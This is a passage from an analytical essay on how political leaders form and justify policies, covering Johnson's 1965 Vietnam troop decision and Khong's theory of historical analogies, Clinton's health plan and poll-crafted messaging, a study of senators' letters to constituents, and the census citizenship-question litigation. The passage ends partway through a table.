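- **Korea, 1950–53.** Communist North Korea invaded the South. American troops drove the invaders back and advanced towards the Chinese border, and China entered the war. South Korea survived.
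- **Dien Bien Phu, 1954.** Vietnamese communists captured a French garrison, and France gave up its war in Indochina.

### How an analogy can shape a decision

Khong defined an analogy as an inference that two events which are alike in one respect may also be alike in another. Lindley (2006), in *Flights of Fancy*, gives his formula:

AX : BX :: AY : BY

Korea and Vietnam seem alike because in both, a communist North attacked a non-communist South. An official remembers that American troops saved South Korea and infers that they could save South Vietnam too.

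Khong thought people making a decision could use an analogy for six tasks. The right-hand column shows how they could use the Korean War for each task when deciding about Vietnam.

| Task | What Korea suggested |
|---|---|
| Define the situation | One country is attacking another, so this is more than a civil war |
| Assess the stakes | Communist governments will try again elsewhere if this attack succeeds |
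| Suggest a response | Send American forces |
| Predict the chance of success | The United States saved South Korea, so it can probably do this |
| Judge whether it is right | Defending a victim of aggression is right |
| Warn of dangers | China may fight if the United States threatens the North too much |

Khong's theory depends heavily on the warning about China, because the other five entries all favour fighting and only this one gives an official a reason to limit the war.

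### The options in February and July

On 27 January 1965 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, told Johnson that "the time has come for harder choices". His memo, which *Wednesday January 27 1965 Vietnam memo* (2015) quotes, described two courses. The United States could use its military power to force the communists to change their policy, or negotiate and try to salvage what little it could. Bundy and Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, tended to favour force.

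Late in 1964, a group of officials compared three options: carrying on as before, bombing North Vietnam hard and fast, and bombing it gradually while offering to talk. In February 1965, after the Viet Cong attacked an American base at Pleiku, Johnson chose something close to the gradual campaign.

The bombing did not rescue South Vietnam. On 7 June General William Westmoreland, the American commander, asked to more than double the number of troops there. McNamara (1965), in *Robert S. McNamara's Advice to President Johnson in 1965*, set out three choices: withdraw, hold on with about 75,000 troops, or expand substantially. Expanding also meant deciding whether to call up the reserves, as McNamara wanted, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff were pressing for much heavier bombing. Johnson therefore had roughly five options in July, and the three analogies support different ones.

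| Option | Munich | Dien Bien Phu | Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw | Against | For | Against |
| Stay at about 75,000 troops | Against | Against | Against |
| Send many more troops without calling up reserves | For | Against | For |
| Send many more troops and call up reserves | For | Against | For, but more likely to alarm China |
| Bomb the North much more heavily | For | Against | Against, because China may enter |

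Johnson chose the third option. He agreed to send the troops in three batches of 30,000 to 40,000, kept tight limits on the bombing and left the reserves at home.

Khong's argument rests on this comparison. The general aim of stopping communism and the Munich analogy both support every option except withdrawal, so neither can explain why Johnson preferred one of those options over the others. The Korean analogy gave him reasons to reject both withdrawal and the harshest escalation, and he rejected both.

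The Korean analogy is hard to dismiss as mere justification, because an analogy used only to sell a war would not need to rule out ways of fighting it. Munich was also a better analogy for selling the war, since it did not remind people of Chinese troops.

### What officials said in private

Johnson and his civilian advisers worried about repeating Korea. *The War Bells Have Rung* (Herring, 2015) describes how they remembered General Douglas MacArthur's advance towards China and how it had hurt President Truman. "I hope you don't pull a MacArthur on me!" Johnson told Westmoreland. On 26 July Johnson told Senator Richard Russell that calling up the reserves would be "too dramatic" and would alarm the Soviet Union and China.

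Johnson's advisers also drew analogies when they met him on 21 July. His aide Jack Valenti's handwritten notes appear in the Office of the Historian's *Notes of Meeting*. George Ball, the under-secretary of state and the main opponent of the war at the meeting, asked whether the Viet Cong might avoid large battles, as they had against the French. Later he showed Johnson a chart relating casualties in Korea to public support for that war. Henry Cabot Lodge, who was about to return to Saigon as ambassador, compared staying out of Vietnam to "our indolence at Munich".

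Johnson asked Ball whether leaving Korea would be like leaving Vietnam. Bundy said it would not, because only Korea had a status quo to preserve. In this brief exchange, officials used history to argue with each other in private, and they were willing to reject a comparison that didn't seem to fit.

A close fit between an analogy and the chosen option does not prove that the analogy influenced the choice. Someone who already wanted a limited war would naturally think of Korea, the limited war that everyone remembered. Khong's argument therefore requires the analogy to have come before the preference. For at least one adviser it did, since Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, had been in charge of Far Eastern affairs at the State Department when China entered the Korean War.

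Khong's interviews are less useful for settling this. The officials were looking back on a lost war, and saying that the comparison with Korea had misled them was more flattering than saying they had feared for their careers. The papers from 1965 deserve more weight, just as documents from the time deserve more weight than Leffler's interviews about Iraq.

### Was the debate real?

The July meetings may have been partly for show. On 1 July Bundy advised Johnson that he would want to "listen hard" to Ball's case for leaving and "then reject his proposal", according to Coleman, Selverstone and Matthews, in *Lyndon Johnson and Robert McNamara on 2 July 1965*. On 17 July, while McNamara was visiting Saigon, his deputy cabled him that Johnson intended to approve the troops. Herring thinks Johnson delayed his decision partly to allow time for deliberation "or at least the appearance of deliberation".

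This weakens the notes of 21 July as evidence. They show Johnson repeatedly asking Ball for an alternative, which strongly suggests that the argument was open. But if he had already made up his mind, he may have asked so that his advisers would feel he had heard everyone.

The reasons could still have been true. Johnson could have decided in June because he feared the consequences of leaving, and then held a meeting in July at which people repeated those fears. His telephone calls are better evidence because he made many of them before 17 July. On 2 July he asked McNamara whether the United States could be sure of winning even if it did everything it could. He also admitted that he was depressed by the proposals in front of him, which sounds more like private doubt than practice for a speech.

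Ball did get a hearing. In a paper that summer, *Cutting Our Losses in South Viet-nam* (available from Teaching American History), he warned that leaving would be much harder once a substantial number of Americans had died, and he thought a careful withdrawal could avoid an excessive loss of prestige. On 21 July Johnson asked him whether other countries would call the United States a "paper tiger" for breaking the word of three presidents. Ball replied that it would be worse if the mightiest power in the world could not defeat guerrillas.

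In *Johnson Recalls His Decision to Commit Troops*, Johnson wrote that Ball had not offered a convincing case or a viable alternative. He said that he had Rusk's worry much on his own mind. Rusk had warned that if the communist world found out that the United States would not keep its commitments, "I don't know where they will stay their hand." A memoir is a poor source for motives, but Valenti's notes contain almost the same words, so Johnson did not invent this exchange later to make himself look better.

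### How well the analogies explain the choice

Officials tested their analogies badly, spending much more time on troop numbers than on whether Vietnam resembled Korea. The Korean War had started with a conventional invasion across a border, whereas the war in Vietnam had begun largely as an insurgency. The only reply to Ball's point about the French came from Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, who said that constant harassment would force the Viet Cong to fight somewhere.

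Khong's answer, drawn from cognitive psychology, is that people tend to choose an analogy because it is familiar and superficially similar, and then hold on to it when the evidence turns against it. Even a bad analogy can therefore influence a decision. This is a fair reply to the view that careless reasoning must be insincere, but motivated reasoning produces the same carelessness.

Officials also drew conflicting lessons from Korea. In March 1965 John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defence, wrote that "French-defeat" and "Korea" syndromes were blocking large deployments of troops. For the officials he had in mind, Korea was a reason to avoid another land war in Asia, but by July it was supposedly a reason to fight one carefully. Historians can use an analogy with two opposite lessons to predict the choice only if they first establish which lesson the officials had learned.

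Johnson's pessimism is also difficult to reconcile with Khong's theory, according to which the comparison with Korea should have made success look likely. Herring found "not a word of optimism" in Johnson's calls during those seven weeks. "I don't believe they're ever going to quit," Johnson told McNamara about the enemy. The comparison may have shaped what he thought he had to lose and how far he dared to go, but it evidently did not convince him that he would win.

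The comparison with 1954 also suggests that a historical lesson was not enough by itself to make a president send troops. When France was losing at Dien Bien Phu, President Eisenhower wrote to Winston Churchill about the failure to stop Hitler in time, and the Korean War had ended only the year before. Eisenhower had both analogies available but did not send American troops. By 1965 the United States had made many more promises to South Vietnam, and Johnson faced the collapse of its army.

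Many historians think domestic politics mattered at least as much as foreign policy. *Perils of Reasoning by Historical Analogy* (Record, 1998) argues that Johnson feared a ruinous backlash at home if he abandoned South Vietnam to communism. Record rates this fear as highly as any other cause of the war, though he thinks the Munich analogy was probably the most influential non-domestic factor. In the summer of 1965, Johnson was trying to get his Great Society laws, including Medicare and voting rights, through Congress and did not want a long debate about the war.

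Khong's method provides a partial answer. Fear of looking weak on communism explains why Johnson wouldn't withdraw, but not why he didn't bomb much harder. The Korea analogy explains that restraint, but so does domestic politics, because a bigger war would have endangered the Great Society. Domestic politics also explains more simply why Johnson didn't call up the reserves, since McNamara told him that doing so would almost surely mean going to Congress. Truman had called up reserves for Korea, so the precedent did not rule out a call-up.

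Herring thinks domestic politics was the main influence on how Johnson fought the war, even though Johnson justified his choices as a way of limiting it. That seems right about the decision on the reserves. The limits on the bombing are different, because Johnson had spent weeks telling people privately that the Joint Chiefs might start a world war. He sometimes exaggerated this danger to frighten doves in Congress, but he also acted on it by refusing what the chiefs wanted.

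Gavan Duffy, another political scientist, objected that structural constraints had narrowed the options before anyone drew analogies. By 1965 any president would have faced a treaty, years of public promises, hostile nuclear powers and a failing ally. *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 5*, part of the Defense Department's secret history of the war, gives this view some support. It describes the troop decision as basically a debate over objectives. Once officials agreed that they would neither leave nor accept a stalemate, sending 44 battalions made more sense than sending 17.

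Khong's approach suggests a reply to Duffy's objection. Ball had the same treaty, promises and China to consider as the other officials, but he wanted to withdraw. Since officials in identical circumstances disagreed, their interpretation of those circumstances must have affected their recommendations. A structural explanation also leaves open why the officials agreed on those objectives, and an analogy that makes defeat look like the start of a larger war could be part of the answer. But Duffy's objection is stronger for the president's final decision than for his officials' advice. Ball did not have to answer to voters or keep a predecessor's promises, and a president persuaded by his advice might still have felt unable to follow it.

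The analogy with Korea probably explains some of Johnson's caution and part of his fear of leaving Vietnam, but not the whole choice. This is less than Khong claimed, though still enough to refute the sceptics who think that historical analogies are only for speeches.

### Seventy per cent to avoid humiliation

The best-known evidence against the official case for the war is also a private document. On 24 March 1965 McNaughton drafted a plan for McNamara and put percentages on American aims in South Vietnam. Hostos Community College's *Proposed Course of Action re* (1965) reproduces it:

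| Weight | Aim |
|---|---|
| 70% | Avoid a humiliating defeat that would damage America's reputation as a guarantor |
| 20% | Keep South Vietnam, and then neighbouring territory, out of Chinese hands |
| 10% | Let the South Vietnamese enjoy a better and freer life |

McNaughton added that the aim was not to "help a friend". But later in the same draft he wrote that one purpose of bombing the North was to show the world how far the United States would go "for a friend".

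McNaughton's draft had put the freedom of South Vietnam's people last among America's aims. Two weeks later, in a speech at Johns Hopkins University, Johnson said that America's objective was South Vietnam's independence and its freedom from attack, and that he wanted its people to be able to run their own country.

The memo is one official's first draft, and nothing in it shows that Johnson would have chosen the same numbers, although people often cite it as if it exposed the government's real motive. But its main point was widely shared. A commentary published by Famous Trials notes that "humiliation", or an equivalent phrase, appears in countless memoranda from that spring and summer. Johnson told people on the telephone that leaving would "lose us our face in the world".

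Johnson also stated this aim in public, but he presented it as a matter of honour, while McNaughton had called it avoiding humiliation. Johnson told the Johns Hopkins audience that other countries relied on America's word, and he talked about commitments to allies again on 28 July. The public and private reasons differed more in their order of importance than in which reasons were included.

The memo is also consistent with Khong's argument. If officials had learned from the 1930s that aggressors watch for weakness, they would naturally care about America's reputation. Rusk's remark about communists not staying their hand combines that lesson with the concern for reputation. But some of the concern was probably pride. Johnson kept talking about not wanting to "tuck tail and run", and he could have disliked that idea without thinking of Munich or Korea.

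McNaughton also planned how to explain a defeat. If even the best efforts failed, he wrote, the government should publicise the "uniqueness and congenital impossibility" of South Vietnam's case. He listed possible explanations, including the country's long borders, its lack of a national tradition and the mess left by the French. Nobody had ordered a withdrawal, but he had prepared a justification for one, and it was largely what officials believed. At the July meeting Lodge made much the same point about the lack of a national tradition, but used it to argue that the United States should ignore the Saigon government and carry on.

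### A resolution drafted before the incident

The Gulf of Tonkin resolution is clearer evidence for the sceptics on the test of order. In the spring of 1964, officials drafted a congressional resolution to give Johnson broad authority to use force in Southeast Asia, but they put it aside on 15 June. According to *Johnson decides against submitting resolution to Congress*, Johnson thought it would "raise a whole series of disagreeable questions" and might endanger his civil rights bill.

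On 2 August 1964 North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked an American destroyer in the Gulf of Tonkin. Two days later the Navy reported a second attack, which almost certainly never happened. Johnson ordered air strikes, and on 5 August he asked Congress for a resolution. In his message, *Promoting the Maintenance of International Peace and Security in Southeast Asia*, he said the week's events would "in any event" have made a resolution essential. Congress passed it on 7 August.

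Officials had drafted a resolution weeks before the incident, so the incident cannot be why they first wanted one. It does explain why they could get one in August. According to Vietnam War Commemoration's *Tonkin Gulf Resolution*, 85 per cent of Americans in one poll approved of how Johnson had handled the crisis and 3 per cent disapproved, and the administration thought the time was right.

Johnson misled Congress by presenting the request as a response to the week's events without revealing that he had considered it before. Having a draft ready was not sinister in itself, since governments prepare for things that may never happen. The doubt about whether the second attack happened further weakens the public case, but the attack would be a pretext only if Johnson knew it had not happened when he made the request.

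Johnson's call with McNamara on 2 July 1965 is evidence that he had not wanted the resolution as cover for the land war he fought later. Recalling when they asked for it, he said, "We had no intention of committing this many ground troops." He had no obvious reason to lie about that to McNamara, who had been there. But he was already planning to rely on the resolution for a purpose he admitted he had not had in mind, and doing so would let him avoid a new vote.

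Other papers show officials thinking about justifications before they needed them. The New York Times, summarising the secret history in 1971, reported that the administration began planning for open war in the spring of 1964, a year before it told the public how deeply it was involved. On 3 September 1964 McNaughton drafted another plan, *Draft of Plan of Action for South Vietnam* (Teaching American History, 1964). He proposed actions that would be legitimate in themselves but might provoke a North Vietnamese response that the United States could use as grounds for escalating.

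That comes very close to ordering a pretext, but it was a draft, and Johnson did not adopt it as written. The attack on Pleiku in February 1965 then gave him grounds for bombing without it. Officials called the first strikes reprisals, but Bundy had already recommended using force, so Pleiku explains when the bombing started much better than it explains the policy. *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 3* traces the "changes in rationale" by which reprisals became a sustained campaign.

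Lindley thinks justifications can shape what leaders do next, so it is a mistake to ask only whether a reason caused a policy or justified it. For example, each time Johnson told the world that America would keep its word, he made leaving Vietnam more embarrassing.

### What Johnson told different people

Johnson adjusted his explanation to his listener. He warned the civil rights leader Martin Luther King Jr. that if Vietnam fell, Thailand and the Philippines would follow, and perhaps eventually West Germany. He told Gerald Ford, the Republican leader in the House, that the new troops would protect the ones already there, and denied that he had authorised offensive operations. He talked to Senator Mike Mansfield, who disliked the war, about finding a way out. He was more candid with Eisenhower, telling him that commanders needed the men to hold their ground so that they could "launch some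 offensives".

Johnson may have meant several of these things. American troops were in danger, and he feared what would happen elsewhere if South Vietnam fell. Herring says it is impossible to tell whether Johnson was planning an exit when he made the promise to Mansfield or just telling a friend what he wanted to hear. The denial to Ford was false, because Johnson had approved the change to active combat in April.

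Johnson held his press conference at noon on 28 July, when he expected fewer people to be watching. The reasons he gave, about appeasement, promises to allies and communism, were ones he and his advisers had also given each other in secret. He then denied that American policy had changed, although McNamara had told him a week earlier that this was "a major change in U.S. policy".

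## The Clinton health plan: polls used to choose the argument

By the 1990s an American president could pay a pollster to test arguments for a policy every week. Dick Morris, one of Bill Clinton's strategists, told a television audience that Clinton "uses polls as often as he breathes", according to the Claremont Review of Books. The records of Clinton's attempt to reform American health care suggest that he chose the plan first and his pollster then helped him decide what to say about it, although many people concluded that he used polls to choose his policies.

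Clinton presented the plan to Congress in September 1993 and gave it up the following summer without a vote on it.

### How Clinton designed the plan

Paul Starr, who advised the White House on health policy, described the process in The American Prospect (2007). He wrote that Clinton settled on the basic model in September 1992, two months before he won the presidency. Specialists called it "managed competition within a budget". In its final form it would have worked like this:

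- Employers pay 80 per cent of the average insurance premium into a regional purchasing body called an alliance.
- People under 65 choose among private insurance plans that the alliance offers, and pay the difference if they pick an expensive one.
- Insurers must accept everyone. The alliance pays them more for older and sicker members, so that they cannot profit by attracting only healthy ones.
- If competition fails to hold down costs, the government limits how fast the average premium can rise.

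Clinton wanted to cover everyone, but he saw health care mainly as an economic problem. Its rising cost threatened to consume government revenue and make any lasting cut in the deficit impossible.

Five days after his inauguration, Bill Clinton put his wife, Hillary, in charge of a health reform task force, with his friend Ira Magaziner directing the work. Starr says they were to develop a policy the president had already adopted, though the press assumed they were choosing it. He adds that the president himself ran the meetings that settled the details.

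Clinton's pollster, Stanley Greenberg, gave a similar account in the Miller Center's *Interview 2 with Stanley Greenberg* (2014), which historians recorded in 2007. He said no research had shaped the plan's creation. In the late spring of 1993, Magaziner spent two days explaining the plan to him and a colleague so that they could start thinking about how to present it.

Greenberg had a motive for saying this, because "poll-driven" was a standard insult against Clinton and an embarrassing description of Greenberg's own job as a pollster. But Starr worked on the policy and had no obvious reason to protect him, and the dates Starr gives support Greenberg's account of the basic model.

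Greenberg's claim is too strong if it covers the size of the plan. In February 1993 he spoke to the task force about public attitudes to health care, according to a timeline from the Miller Center (2005). He also polled on what kinds of reform people wanted and urged Clinton to be bold. In May, when Clinton's advisers were sharply divided over how generous the benefits should be, he attended a long meeting about the plan's scope.

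Clinton chose generous benefits and a new prescription drug programme for the elderly. Starr remembers an "enthusiasm theory" in the White House that a plan with fierce opponents needed equally passionate supporters, and that nobody would feel passionate about a bare minimum. Clinton also said at one meeting that Franklin Roosevelt had won re-election in 1936, with the Depression still going on, because he had passed Social Security, and that health security might do the same for him. So the expected public reaction influenced how much the plan offered, though not how it worked.

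Greenberg polled on at least one way of paying for the plan that he thought was a bad idea, a value-added tax, and said he did so "only to get it off the table". A pollster can evidently use a survey to win an argument inside the government as well as outside it.

### Crafted talk

In *Politicians Don't Pander* (2000), the political scientists Lawrence Jacobs and Robert Shapiro made the health plan their main case against the idea that politicians follow polls. They drew on interviews and White House papers, and concluded that ideology, personal preference and the demands of political allies had driven the decisions about the plan. In their account, the White House tracked public opinion to win support for what it had already chosen.

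In what Jacobs and Shapiro called "crafted talk", politicians who want an unpopular or unfamiliar policy, and also want to be re-elected, use polls and focus groups to find the words, symbols and arguments that will make the policy attractive. They repeat a message that brings one consideration to mind, such as the fear of losing insurance, and hope that people will judge the whole proposal by it. They do not usually try to persuade people on the merits of each provision. Jacobs and Shapiro quoted consultants from both parties who admitted that politicians use a poll "to reshape your argumentation for the program so that the public supports it".

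They also compared government policy with opinion polls. The Minnesota Daily's *Study shows Clinton ignored public will* reported that they found 38 cases from Clinton's first two years in which the public wanted a change in policy. The government changed policy as the public wanted in 14 of them, or 37 per cent, compared with 67 per cent in Ronald Reagan's second term. These figures are weaker evidence about Clinton's own reasoning than the interviews are, because Congress could block changes that both he and the public wanted.

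Greenberg's memories of Clinton's first budget fit their argument better than the figures do. During the campaign, Clinton had promised large public investments. Greenberg tested the economic plan in surveys with and without the investments. Without them, it had at best about 40 per cent support. Clinton went ahead with almost no investment because his economic team had committed him to cutting the deficit. Greenberg then polled nearly every week to find a way to sell a plan he had advised against. By the end, he had found a message about the deficit that a majority supported.

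The economists argued that a smaller deficit would lower long-term interest rates and so help the economy grow. Greenberg said this argument had played no part in the campaign's economic discussions and that "we only backed into it". He saw it as a justification that came after the decision, while the economists who persuaded Clinton saw it as the reason for the decision. The test of order would therefore give opposite results for this budget depending on whether one used the pollster's files or the Treasury's.

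Clinton's aides did the same in foreign policy at least once. After Clinton had decided to intervene in Haiti, George Stephanopoulos, a senior aide, asked Greenberg to test rationales for it, including humanitarian concern, national security and the prospect of mass migration to Florida. None of these three was necessarily false, and any of them could have influenced Clinton before Greenberg tested it. Robert Teeter had given the elder Bush similar help in 1990.

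Clinton's opponents also crafted their talk. Republicans attacked "big government", which reminded people of their unease with Washington. Greenberg thought the most effective attack was the warning that the government would make people's medical decisions for them. He was less impressed by the insurance industry's famous television advertisements, in which a couple named Harry and Louise worried about the plan. He found no difference in opinion between places where the advertisements ran and places where they didn't.

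In a 1993 memo, the Republican strategist William Kristol warned fellow opponents that comprehensive reform would become entrenched, as the New Deal had, and permanently change the relationship between citizens and government, according to Penn Today's *Stable condition*. A sincere opponent of big government could fear that, but it is an odd argument to put to voters, since a programme usually becomes entrenched because people like it, and "The government will get between you and your doctor" was a much better slogan for the same side.

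Jacobs and Shapiro thought opponents had the easier task, because they only had to make people uncertain. Public support for the plan fell by roughly 20 percentage points between September 1993 and the following summer. Jacobs and Shapiro blamed Clinton's overconfidence. In their view, he believed that well-chosen words could win majority support for almost anything, so he proposed more than he could persuade the public to accept.

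### Selecting a true reason

Cost was Clinton's main reason for reform and also what voters worried about most. Yet in his address to Congress he promised Americans "health security" and held up a card that would guarantee them insurance nobody could take away. Greenberg explained the choice in The New Republic's *Repeat the Question*, saying that the idea of guaranteed coverage aroused the strongest feelings in his polls and held up best against opponents' attacks.

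Cost was much harder to talk about. Half the country expected reform to bring new taxes. Few people understood the alliances, and those who did mostly disliked them. The limits on premiums drew attention to how large a role the government would have. When anyone asked about costs, Greenberg wrote, he and the other political advisers "would mumble, look down at our shoes" or leave the answer to the technical experts.

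The private and public reasons seem not to match, but Greenberg did not find security as a reason in a survey and add it to the plan. Universal coverage had been part of the model since September 1992, and Clinton took risks for it. In January 1994 he threatened to veto any bill that did not cover everyone. Greenberg had favoured the threat but later thought it had limited Clinton's options. The threat was partly a bargaining move, but a president who cared only about cost could have settled for a cheaper bill that covered fewer people.

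Clinton therefore selected a reason from those he already had. He would have been inventing one if he had designed the plan purely to limit spending, learned from Greenberg that voters feared losing their insurance, and then announced that security had been his purpose all along. Polls can help a politician do either, so we cannot tell which he did from a memo that recommends the word "security". To show that he invented the reason, a sceptic would need to find that the aim was missing from the earlier drafts, or that Clinton gave it up as soon as it became inconvenient.

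The plan also had serious technical reasons behind it that were too complicated for slogans. For example, it would have paid insurers extra for sicker members. An insurer that receives the same premium for a healthy customer as for one with diabetes makes money by driving the second one away, and it will try to do so even if a rule says it must accept everyone. Greenberg looked for ways to explain the mechanics and concluded, "It was not explainable." He joked that half of all Americans would have to take part in a deliberative poll, in which people study a subject before giving their opinion. The absence of such reasons from Clinton's speeches doesn't show that they didn't matter to him.

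Some omissions are manipulative in the sense Jacobs and Shapiro took from the political scientist John Zaller, which is leading people to views they would reject "if aware of the best available information and analysis". A politician can do this while giving a true reason. Few voters would have turned against the plan on learning how it paid for diabetics, but many might have on learning about the limits on premiums, so the White House had good reason to avoid discussing those limits.

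The pollster Daniel Yankelovich questioned this standard in *Guise and Pols*, published in The American Prospect. He accepted that politicians had become less responsive, but thought Jacobs and Shapiro separated the public's choices too sharply from the politicians'. On complicated questions, most people have values but no settled policy preference, and they form one partly by listening to leaders. If so, a change in opinion after a speech may be a sign of leadership rather than manipulation, and polls alone can't show which. He is right about that, but the public's reliance on leaders also makes leaders more responsible for what they leave out.

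Barack Obama's allies also had to choose which arguments to make for his health law in 2010, after it had passed. That August they stopped claiming that it would reduce costs and the deficit, according to a Politico article reposted by PNHP (2010), a campaign for public health insurance. According to slides quoted by the Cato Institute (2010), a libertarian think tank, many people did not believe the law would help the economy. Withdrawing the claim for this reason is less suspicious than many such withdrawals, including the one after nobody found weapons in Iraq, because a reason that voters doubt may still have moved the people who wrote the law.

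### Two letters to every senator

Clinton gave the whole country one argument at a time, but legislators who answer letters can give each voter a different one. *Explaining Explanations* (Grose, Malhotra and Van Houweling, 2015) describes an experiment on all 100 US senators. It took place after an immigration reform bill failed in the Senate when its supporters lost a cloture vote, a vote to end debate so that the Senate could decide on the bill.

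Each senator received two letters from constituents in his or her own state, one supporting the reform and one opposing it. The wording of each letter was the same for every senator. The researchers could therefore compare two replies from the same senator, so differences between senators could not explain what they found.

The senators' offices were as likely to answer constituents who disagreed with the senator as those who agreed, and as likely to tell them how the senator had voted. But a senator who had voted for cloture was more likely to also mention support for border security spending or tougher enforcement when replying to an opponent of immigration. A senator who had voted against cloture would tell a supporter of immigration about efforts to reunite families or admit more skilled workers. The researchers called this "compensating".

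They then randomly assigned members of the public to read examples of the real replies. People were more likely to support a legislator who added positions chosen to please them than one who only explained the vote. Many were also wrong afterwards about how the legislator had voted, even though it was in the reply.

Readers came away with a false belief from letters that accurately reported the vote. This result bears less directly on why the senators voted as they did. A senator can sincerely want both an immigration bill and a stronger border, and staff usually draft this kind of letter. The replies show what an office thought the constituent would like to hear. Finding out whether border security influenced the vote would require something written before it.

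*How Do Elites Speak About Immigrants and Refugees*, a 2024 working paper on legislators' tweets, found that Democrats gave immigration more prominence as the Hispanic share of the population they represented rose. Republicans did not. The Democratic pattern may have an innocent explanation, since a legislator with many Hispanic constituents probably hears more about immigration. Republicans were more positive about "refugees" than about "immigrants", in part because they used "refugees" for people who might flee Hong Kong, so the difference in tone partly reflected a difference in whom they were discussing.

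A politician can also survive an unpopular vote without tailoring the explanation. Curt Bramble, a Republican state senator in Utah, helped sponsor a bill that let undocumented workers earn permits, although about two-thirds of his constituents wanted only enforcement. *Governing* reports that he defended the bill in letters and at town hall meetings and easily won re-election. One election is not enough to show that his explanations saved him, but he evidently did not need to hide his support for the bill.

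### When presidents change the policy

Presidents do sometimes change a policy to suit the public. In *Who Leads Whom?* (2005), a study of presidents from Eisenhower to Clinton, Canes-Wrone looked for cases of pandering, by which she meant promoting a popular policy despite having information that it might not be in voters' interest. She told the Princeton Weekly Bulletin in a 2006 Q&A that pandering was most likely when an election was near and the president expected a close race.

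Jimmy Carter had promoted an expansion of humanitarian aid, but proposed cutting that aid during the 1980 campaign. The elder Bush opposed extending unemployment benefits during the recession of the early 1990s, until the election approached and he "found reasons" to support the extension. Canes-Wrone checked whether changes in the policies or in the world could explain such reversals. She also found the pattern in a larger set of policies, but still thought pandering was rarer than most people believe.

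In *Private Polls and Presidential Policymaking*, Shoon Murray (2023) found that public opinion had constrained Reagan more than Jacobs and Shapiro's argument would suggest. Murray compared Reagan's actions up to 1984 with the private surveys his pollster had carried out on 129 issues. On domestic issues that were highly popular and visible in the media, his administration acted in line with public opinion more than 70 per cent of the time. It pushed the parts of the conservative agenda that people liked and avoided others that party activists cared about. Some of that agreement probably arose because Reagan and the public wanted the same thing. Even so, using polls to decide which of one's beliefs to act on affects policy as well as wording.

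Jacobs and Shapiro allowed for exceptions of this kind, including the rise in the minimum wage just before the 1996 election. One of their chapters also describes Clinton moving towards the average voter on welfare and the budget after his party's defeat in 1994, which the Claremont reviewer called "a major qualification, to say the least" to their argument. That objection weakens a general claim that politicians ignore polls, but it barely affects their account of the health plan. When support was falling in about May 1994, Greenberg proposed withdrawing the plan, blaming Republicans for blocking it and moving on to crime and welfare, rather than redesigning the plan to fit the polls.

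Their claim that responsiveness has declined since the 1970s is a separate matter, and politicians used polls this way before then. Hadley Cantril, who supplied Franklin Roosevelt with polls, wrote that as far as he knew Roosevelt "never altered his goals because public opinion appeared against him" (quoted in Sudman, 1982). Roosevelt treated the reports like military intelligence for planning a campaign.

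A leader who follows the polls can still rationalise, though people who accuse politicians of rationalising often assume that such a leader would at least be honest. Bush could hardly have told voters that he now supported unemployment benefits because he was afraid of losing. He had to defend the change on its merits, and if Canes-Wrone is right about his motive, those merits had not changed his mind. Clinton talked about security when he was thinking mostly about cost, but security was a reason he actually held.

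## The US census citizenship question: a court looks behind the stated reason

In 2017, US Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross wanted the 2020 census to ask every household about citizenship. Clinton's pollster had helped him choose among reasons he already had, but Ross's policy director, Earl Comstock, did not know why Ross wanted the question. He still saw it as his task to "find the best rationale". The phrase appears in the Supreme Court's ruling in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), which kept the question off the form. Opponents of the question had sued, and the lawsuit made more than 12,000 pages of internal papers public within months of Ross's decision to add it.

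The US government counts the whole population every ten years and uses the results to divide seats in the House of Representatives among the states and to distribute federal money. States also use the results to draw electoral districts. Until 1950 the census usually asked all households about citizenship or place of birth. Later it asked only a sample, and since 2010 the question has appeared only on a separate yearly survey of about 2.6 per cent of households. The Census Bureau, which is part of the Commerce Department, had long resisted asking everyone again because it expected the question to make noncitizens avoid the census, which would make the count less accurate.

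### The search for a department to ask

Ross began working on the question about a week after he took office in early 2017. The court record shows what followed:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2017 | Ross sends Congress the list of subjects for the 2020 census, without citizenship |
| During 2017 | Comstock tries to get a request for citizenship data from the Department of Homeland Security and from the office that runs the immigration courts, and fails with both |
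| Later in 2017 | Comstock asks staff whether Ross can add the question without a request. Staff suggest that the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division might make one, and Ross contacts the attorney general |
| December 2017 | The Justice Department formally asks for the question, citing the Voting Rights Act |
| March 2018 | Ross announces the question and says he is acting on that request |
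| June 2018 | Ross admits in a second memo that he had been considering the question since early 2017 and had asked whether the Justice Department would request it |

The reason in the December letter was plausible on its face. The Voting Rights Act forbids states from drawing districts that dilute minority votes. In a vote-dilution case, a court asks whether a minority group could form a majority of the voting-age citizens in some district. According to the letter, the yearly survey had wide margins of error and gave no figures for single census blocks, the small areas from which states build districts.

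Ross meant his second memo to provide background, but his opponents used it to argue that he must have left papers out of the official record. The trial judge agreed and allowed them to question officials under oath. Ross himself never testified, because the Supreme Court blocked his deposition.

### Why the Court called the reason "contrived"

Chief Justice John Roberts, who wrote the main opinion, began with what officials may do. They may take office already wanting a policy, ask other departments for support and have lawyers work out a legal basis for it. They may also have political motives they never mention. A court may not reject a stated reason just because the official had others. By this standard, the elder Bush's silence about polls and Clinton's silence about premium limits would have been acceptable.

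Roberts nevertheless found a mismatch between Ross's decision and his explanation. There was no sign in the papers that Ross had the Voting Rights Act in mind when he started. The Justice Department had shown no interest until he rang the attorney general, and its letter drew heavily on material from Commerce. The department then refused to meet the Census Bureau to discuss other ways of getting the data. Roberts concluded that the only reason Ross had given "seems to have been contrived".

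The word "only" matters because Roberts thought the voting-rights reason did not explain Ross's decision at all, and Ross had offered no other reason for a court to examine.

Roberts was the only justice in the majority on both main points. The four other conservatives agreed with him that the evidence could support Ross's choice, and the four liberals agreed that the explanation was not genuine. The Court therefore sent the decision back to the Commerce Department without ruling that a citizenship question was unlawful. In principle, Ross could have tried again with a better explanation.

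The record also does well on the three tests. Ross wanted the question before anyone had suggested the Voting Rights Act to him, so the Act can't be why he first wanted it. Comstock's account of his job is the kind of evidence that counted heavily in the worked odds on the Iran war, and it is more direct than the Downing Street memo's second-hand report. The Justice Department official who wrote the December letter admitted under oath that the question was "not necessary" for enforcing the Act.

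The Census Bureau even offered the equivalent of a cheap repair. It told Ross that it could supply citizenship figures for each block from existing government records, such as those of the Social Security Administration, and use a statistical model for people without records. Justice Stephen Breyer, one of the liberals, set out why the Bureau thought that also asking the question would make the figures worse:

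| Group | Number | What asking would add |
|---|---|---|
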